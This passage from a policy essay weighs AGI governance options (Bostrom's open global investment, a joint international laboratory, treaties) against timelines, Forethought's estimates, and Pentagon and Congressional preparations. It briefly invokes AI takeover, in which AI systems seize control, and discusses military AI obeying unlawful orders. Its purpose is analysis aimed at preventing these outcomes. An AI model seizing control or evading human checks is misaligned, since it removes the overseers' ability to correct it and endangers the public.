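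If AGI arrives late, this plan would benefit, because partners could fix its problems while the stakes were still fairly low. But China would face a larger bloc, and might see it as a Manhattan Project with more members. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until last, and by then China could have spent years on its own project. The plan would be safer if the partnership offered China limits on training at the start.

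**Open global investment.** In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI development to companies and letting people and governments worldwide buy shares. A foreign government might own up to 20% of a company. The host government would regulate the company and could halt dangerous work, but would promise not to nationalise it. Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the leading project will be less tempted to race against it or sabotage it.

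Bostrom also thinks this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He estimates inequality, on a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.90–0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American state project, even if every American had an equal say in it. The difference is modest, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on governments or charities to buy shares for them.

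The plan's weak point is the United States' promise not to nationalise the company. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad and giving several countries a cryptographic key each. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages, so if the United States seized the company, they could together shut it down. The Pentagon seems unlikely to accept this for a system it considered vital. Its treatment of Anthropic in 2026 would also make foreign investors nervous.

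Bostrom recommends the open investment model especially for short timelines, because it resembles the existing industry and needs no new institution. That advantage shrinks if AGI comes after 2030 and governments have time to build something else. A later arrival also gives governments more time to break their promises. Bostrom thinks a treaty could eventually back up the investors' rights, so open investment could serve as a first stage while countries negotiate one.

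**A joint international laboratory.** Governments could instead build AGI together, in a worldwide version of the "CERN for AI" proposed for Europe. If the United States and China both belonged, neither would have to fear that the other alone would control it. CERN was first proposed in December 1949 and legally founded in September 1954, just under five years later. The fusion project ITER is a closer match because it includes the United States, China and Russia. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed it to Ronald Reagan in 1985, members signed the agreement in 2006, and the reactor is still unfinished.

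Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world could keep dangerous models secret or work as fast as a company. He also points out that a joint laboratory would not stop its members from running their own projects. When many countries created Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, with votes roughly in proportion to investment, the Soviet Union and its allies set up a competitor. A joint laboratory would reduce the risk of a race only if a treaty banned or limited national projects, so it would face the same verification problems as the treaty. This proposal depends more than the others on AGI arriving late.

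### Does delay make agreement easier?

If AGI arrives after 2030, engineers would have more time to test ways of monitoring chips, and the new American-Chinese dialogue would have more time to grow into serious negotiations. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. An AI accident short of a catastrophe could have a similar effect, and the longer AGI takes to arrive, the more likely such an accident is to happen while an agreement can still help.

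But an agreement would have to cover more countries and companies. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each product on the nuclear export control list, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration makes the threat to cut off a violator's chips powerful, but it may not last. If China develops its own advanced chipmaking machines by the mid-2030s, the United States and its allies will lose most of their leverage over the country whose compliance they most need.

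Better methods would weaken limits on computing power too. Suppose the first AGI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train in 2032. If methods keep improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent models, training an equally capable system would take less than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2035. Treaty inspectors who began by monitoring a dozen enormous data centres would soon have to monitor hundreds of smaller ones.

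The reason for AGI's delay affects both sides of this balance. A chip shortage would keep hardware scarce and easy to track. A deliberate slowdown would mean the main powers already had some agreement to build on. If AGI needed a new method, governments might spend years learning to count chips and then find that something else had become more useful to track.

A few extra years would probably help negotiators, because even a simple treaty takes two or three years and the chip supply is still concentrated. By the late 2030s, further delay could well hurt more than it helps, with more states able to build AGI and fewer ways to stop them. The first years of a delay would therefore help negotiators more than the later ones.

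## What should be done differently if AGI may come later?

Most of Campos and Ace's 2022 paper is advice on reducing the risks from AI. Some of it has held up well, but the advice about governments has not.

### The 2022 recommendations

Campos and Ace wanted people to concentrate on the companies if AGI was coming before 2030. There were fewer than 15 to persuade, and researchers there who started taking the risks seriously might switch from making AI more capable to making it safer. They favoured recruiting senior researchers and very motivated young people, who could contribute within a few years. They wanted funders to back good projects immediately rather than wait two years for better founders. They also advised against publicising the risks of AGI, because it is hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, and a government that understood its power might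 join the race.

If AGI was coming later, they recommended working with national governments, for example as a civil servant or recognised expert. They also recommended building a community of AI safety researchers in China through contacts with Chinese scientists, and never presenting this as a contest between China and the United States. Above all, they recommended general community building, because a student who takes up the subject today may do their best work many years from now.

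Their percentages run from 60% for avoiding publicity to 90% for community building. Like their 85% for China, these figures only compare the early case with the late one, so the 65% for working with governments doesn't show whether that work is a good use of someone's time.

The advice to avoid alerting governments no longer applies, because Campos and Ace limited it to a world in which governments knew little about AGI. They thought that once officials were discussing AGI, it would probably be good to talk to them about accidents. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, although Lawfare notes that the law does not define the term. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment proposing a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon's AI office. Campos also worried that governments would respond to warnings by racing to build a safe AGI before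 China built a dangerous one, because misuse by an enemy is easier to understand than an accident. That danger remains, and is a reason to explain the risk of accidents to defence officials now.

It looks useful to work with companies now, whenever AGI arrives. Participants in the 2025 workshop thought a government-led project would most likely rely on companies' researchers, who would bring their safety practices with them. Working with the American government also looks useful either way, since it already buys frontier models and argues with companies about their terms. The advice about China still applies mainly if AGI comes late, because the community it calls for takes years to build and China's chances of leading improve with time.

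### How much better is a later date?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a January research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, asks in which scenarios people can do the most good. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research, which could come before AGI:

- **2027.** One of the leading American companies very likely builds transformative AI, in a world much like today's.
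- **2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might. The current companies may have lost their lead to other companies or to a government project.
- **2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has been part of ordinary life for years.

Taylor and MacAskill then estimated how good the future would be for each date if humanity avoided an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and multiplied the chances of meeting four conditions. They estimated each chance given that the conditions above it had been met.

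| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
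| They reflect well and can strike deals with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four, as published | 21% | 27% | 14% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

On these figures, the future is worth roughly 30–50% more if AGI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it arrives in 2045. The 90% figure seems to come from an arithmetic error. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 16%, not 14%, which would make 2035 about 75% better than 2045.

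The 2027 scenario is worse mainly because fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Taylor put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at about 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. Faster progress also gives people less time to decide which values to build into AI. The 2045 scenario is worse because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence. Taylor gave China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage over every other country in the 2027 scenario and a 50% chance in the 2045 scenario.

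Forethought calls the note rough, and Taylor and MacAskill say they could have rated the shortest timeline best if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. They also describe many of the inputs as guesses they can't fully explain. Those guesses strongly affect the result, since most of the improvement from 2027 to 2035 comes from the last two conditions, on which the two disagree widely. Their figures are therefore weak evidence that 2035 is better than 2027. Their reasoning is more useful, because it shows how a delay can reduce one danger and make another worse.

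Forethought's advice depends on the kind of work. Researchers who can start now should probably focus on preventing an AI takeover in case AGI arrives soon. Funders should plan for AGI closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. People trying to improve futures in which AI does not take over, for example by preventing coups, should plan for even later dates. Much of the work on making a defence project accountable is of this last kind. However, Forethought expects safety researchers to have less access to the leaders of a government project than they now have to company executives, even after they have had time to build political connections.

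### Should forecasts change plans at all?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, argued that people mostly shouldn't act differently if AGI may come later. He accepted that someone expecting AGI in one year should act differently from someone expecting it in 100. Between such extremes, he thought the same things needed doing as soon as possible, such as assessing the risks of new models, starting serious regulation and getting competent people into companies and governments. He also said that accurate forecasts had not helped him much. He and his colleagues had correctly expected language and image models to improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but they still had to study the risks of each system once it existed.

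Brundage partly changed his mind two years later. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he still thought that many of the right policies depended little on when AGI arrives, but he had concluded that most policymakers act only when they think a problem is urgent. By December 2024 his advice did depend on the date, and *Time's Up for AI Policy* told people to help within months rather than plan for an impact several years away. He wanted comprehensive American regulation, many more government AI specialists with security clearances, and significant progress in talks on military AI by the end of 2025. Congress has still not passed comprehensive regulation. The list would still be reasonable if AGI arrived in 2033, which supports his original view about what to do, though not about how fast to do it.

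One reader of Campos and Ace objected that nobody should plan around a single date when uncertainty is so large. Moving the median by two years, the reader argued, changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. This is true of wide distributions. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, moving the median from 12 years away to 14 lowers the chance of arrival within four years from 21% to 18%. But moving it from two years away to four lowers that chance from 75% to 50%, so people with short timelines have more reason to care about small changes in the median.

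The reader also disliked the advice to take bigger gambles if AGI is near, arguing that such gambles appeal mainly to people who are overconfident about the date. Campos agreed that large funders should spread their funding across different AGI dates, but thought individuals can't optimise for every year and would do better to choose a date by which their part of the problem should be solved.

Ord's Forethought essay argues for planning for the whole range of dates when AGI might arrive. A minister who hears that AGI could come in three years or 30 may plan only for the more convenient date. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but thinks that people already working on AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. One example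 is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. Ord gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

The forecasts of November 2026 make that calculation look much worse for slow projects. If AGI has a 10–33% chance of arriving after 2030, and its earlier arrival would make a project worthless, then a project that produces results at the end of 2030 keeps only 10–33% of its expected value. To be worth choosing, it would have to be three to ten times as valuable as the best quick alternative, and only a few slow projects are.

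Delaney's *What timelines to act on* sorts work by which AGI timelines it suits. Policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, and American government policy work can matter on almost all of them. Policy work in China and in middle powers matters more on medium and long timelines, as do community building and becoming senior in a career. Delaney sees good reasons to focus on early AGI and good reasons to focus on later AGI. If AGI comes early, few people will have had time to work on it, so each of them matters more, and it is easier to predict how it will be built. If it comes later, today's junior staff will have become senior, and a different American administration might be more willing to regulate.

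Delaney leans slightly towards early dates and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. In the Metaculus forecast of February 2026, that date is around 2030. For someone whose median is the end of 2028, it is around the end of 2027, assuming the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. Delaney still suggests that people specialise, with company staff and key officials focusing on very short timelines and school pupils on longer ones.

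A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a simpler rule, which is to prepare for early arrival now and for late arrival later. This is sensible for work that can wait, but it fails when steps have to follow one another over several years, as they often do in government.

### What needs years of preparation?

A defence ministry that might build AGI in the 2030s will need people who understand AI safety and are cleared to see the project. Clearances are slow, and the Pentagon's responsible AI division was mostly unstaffed in early 2026. Oliverio reports that the GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the division's staffing needs and give its working council a formal charter. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the parent office's website now names only two officials and that the Pentagon would not say who runs Maven.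 An anonymous source said several other senior posts were empty.

The Pentagon could start by giving security clearances to a few dozen specialists and letting them work at AI companies for part of each year to keep their knowledge current. Fifty people at $400,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million a year, which is very little for the Pentagon. If AGI comes early, the main drawback is that some of them will have spent 2027 applying for clearances when they could have been making a company's model safer. They would still be useful for testing the models the Pentagon buys, so this is probably the easiest of the preparations to justify.

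Congress also needs a way to find out about a secret project. The model assessments Congress has ordered could miss one because they exempt research systems and systems with few users. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess the exempted systems, and perhaps to require standards for them.

Congress could set a stronger rule, modelled on the one for autonomous weapons, that requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees whenever it starts training a large general model. When the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must now send the committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, which can have a classified annex. The current reporting rules on these weapons took three annual defence acts to build up, so a similar effort that began with the next act might finish around 2029.

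The notice would need a clear trigger. "AGI" is too vague, and a compute threshold alone would miss some very capable models, so the trigger should probably combine training compute with test results. Congress could also hold government laboratories to the requirements in the Senate bill on large AI contractors. Vincent reports that the bill would make companies disclose who has access to their models' parameters and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate.

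If AGI comes early, lawmakers will have used up some of their bargaining power on a laboratory that does not exist instead of on existing companies. Writing the rule to cover contractors as well would avoid most of this problem.

Rules on what military AI may obey will take longer, because lawyers must agree on them before engineers can train and test models to follow them. The current policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to control each shot. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update the policy within 90 days and to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Basumallik and colleagues describe a House draft that would require procedures for identifying the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

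These rules help establish who is responsible, but they do little about an unlawful order from the top of the chain of command. A better rule would specify what the system must do with such an order and who may change its training on this point. At least two institutions should have to approve any change, so that a president or a general could not make one alone. The Pentagon may resist, since its January 2026 strategy states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

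If AGI comes early and a company builds it, the Pentagon could put much of this work into the contract. The greater danger is a hurried rule that simply tells AI to obey its commander, because that would make a coup easier. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to review it. An expiry date would be useful here too, as long as the old safeguards stayed in force until Congress replaced them.

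Contacts between armed forces are inexpensive but slow to develop. The United States proposed talks with the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea in 1968, and the two navies reached an agreement in 1972. They then met every year to discuss dangerous encounters, even when relations were otherwise poor. The American and Chinese armed forces have not kept up contact as reliably. China cancelled several military channels in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only in November 2023.

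The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are now developing would be more useful if the officers on each side already knew each other. They could begin with practical questions, such as how to tell a malfunctioning drone from an attack, and later discuss what each side would do if it suspected the other of training AGI at a military site. If AGI comes early, the two countries will have spent very little money, and even a few meetings could help in a crisis. The meetings would do more harm if either government mistook their friendliness for evidence that the other had no secret project.
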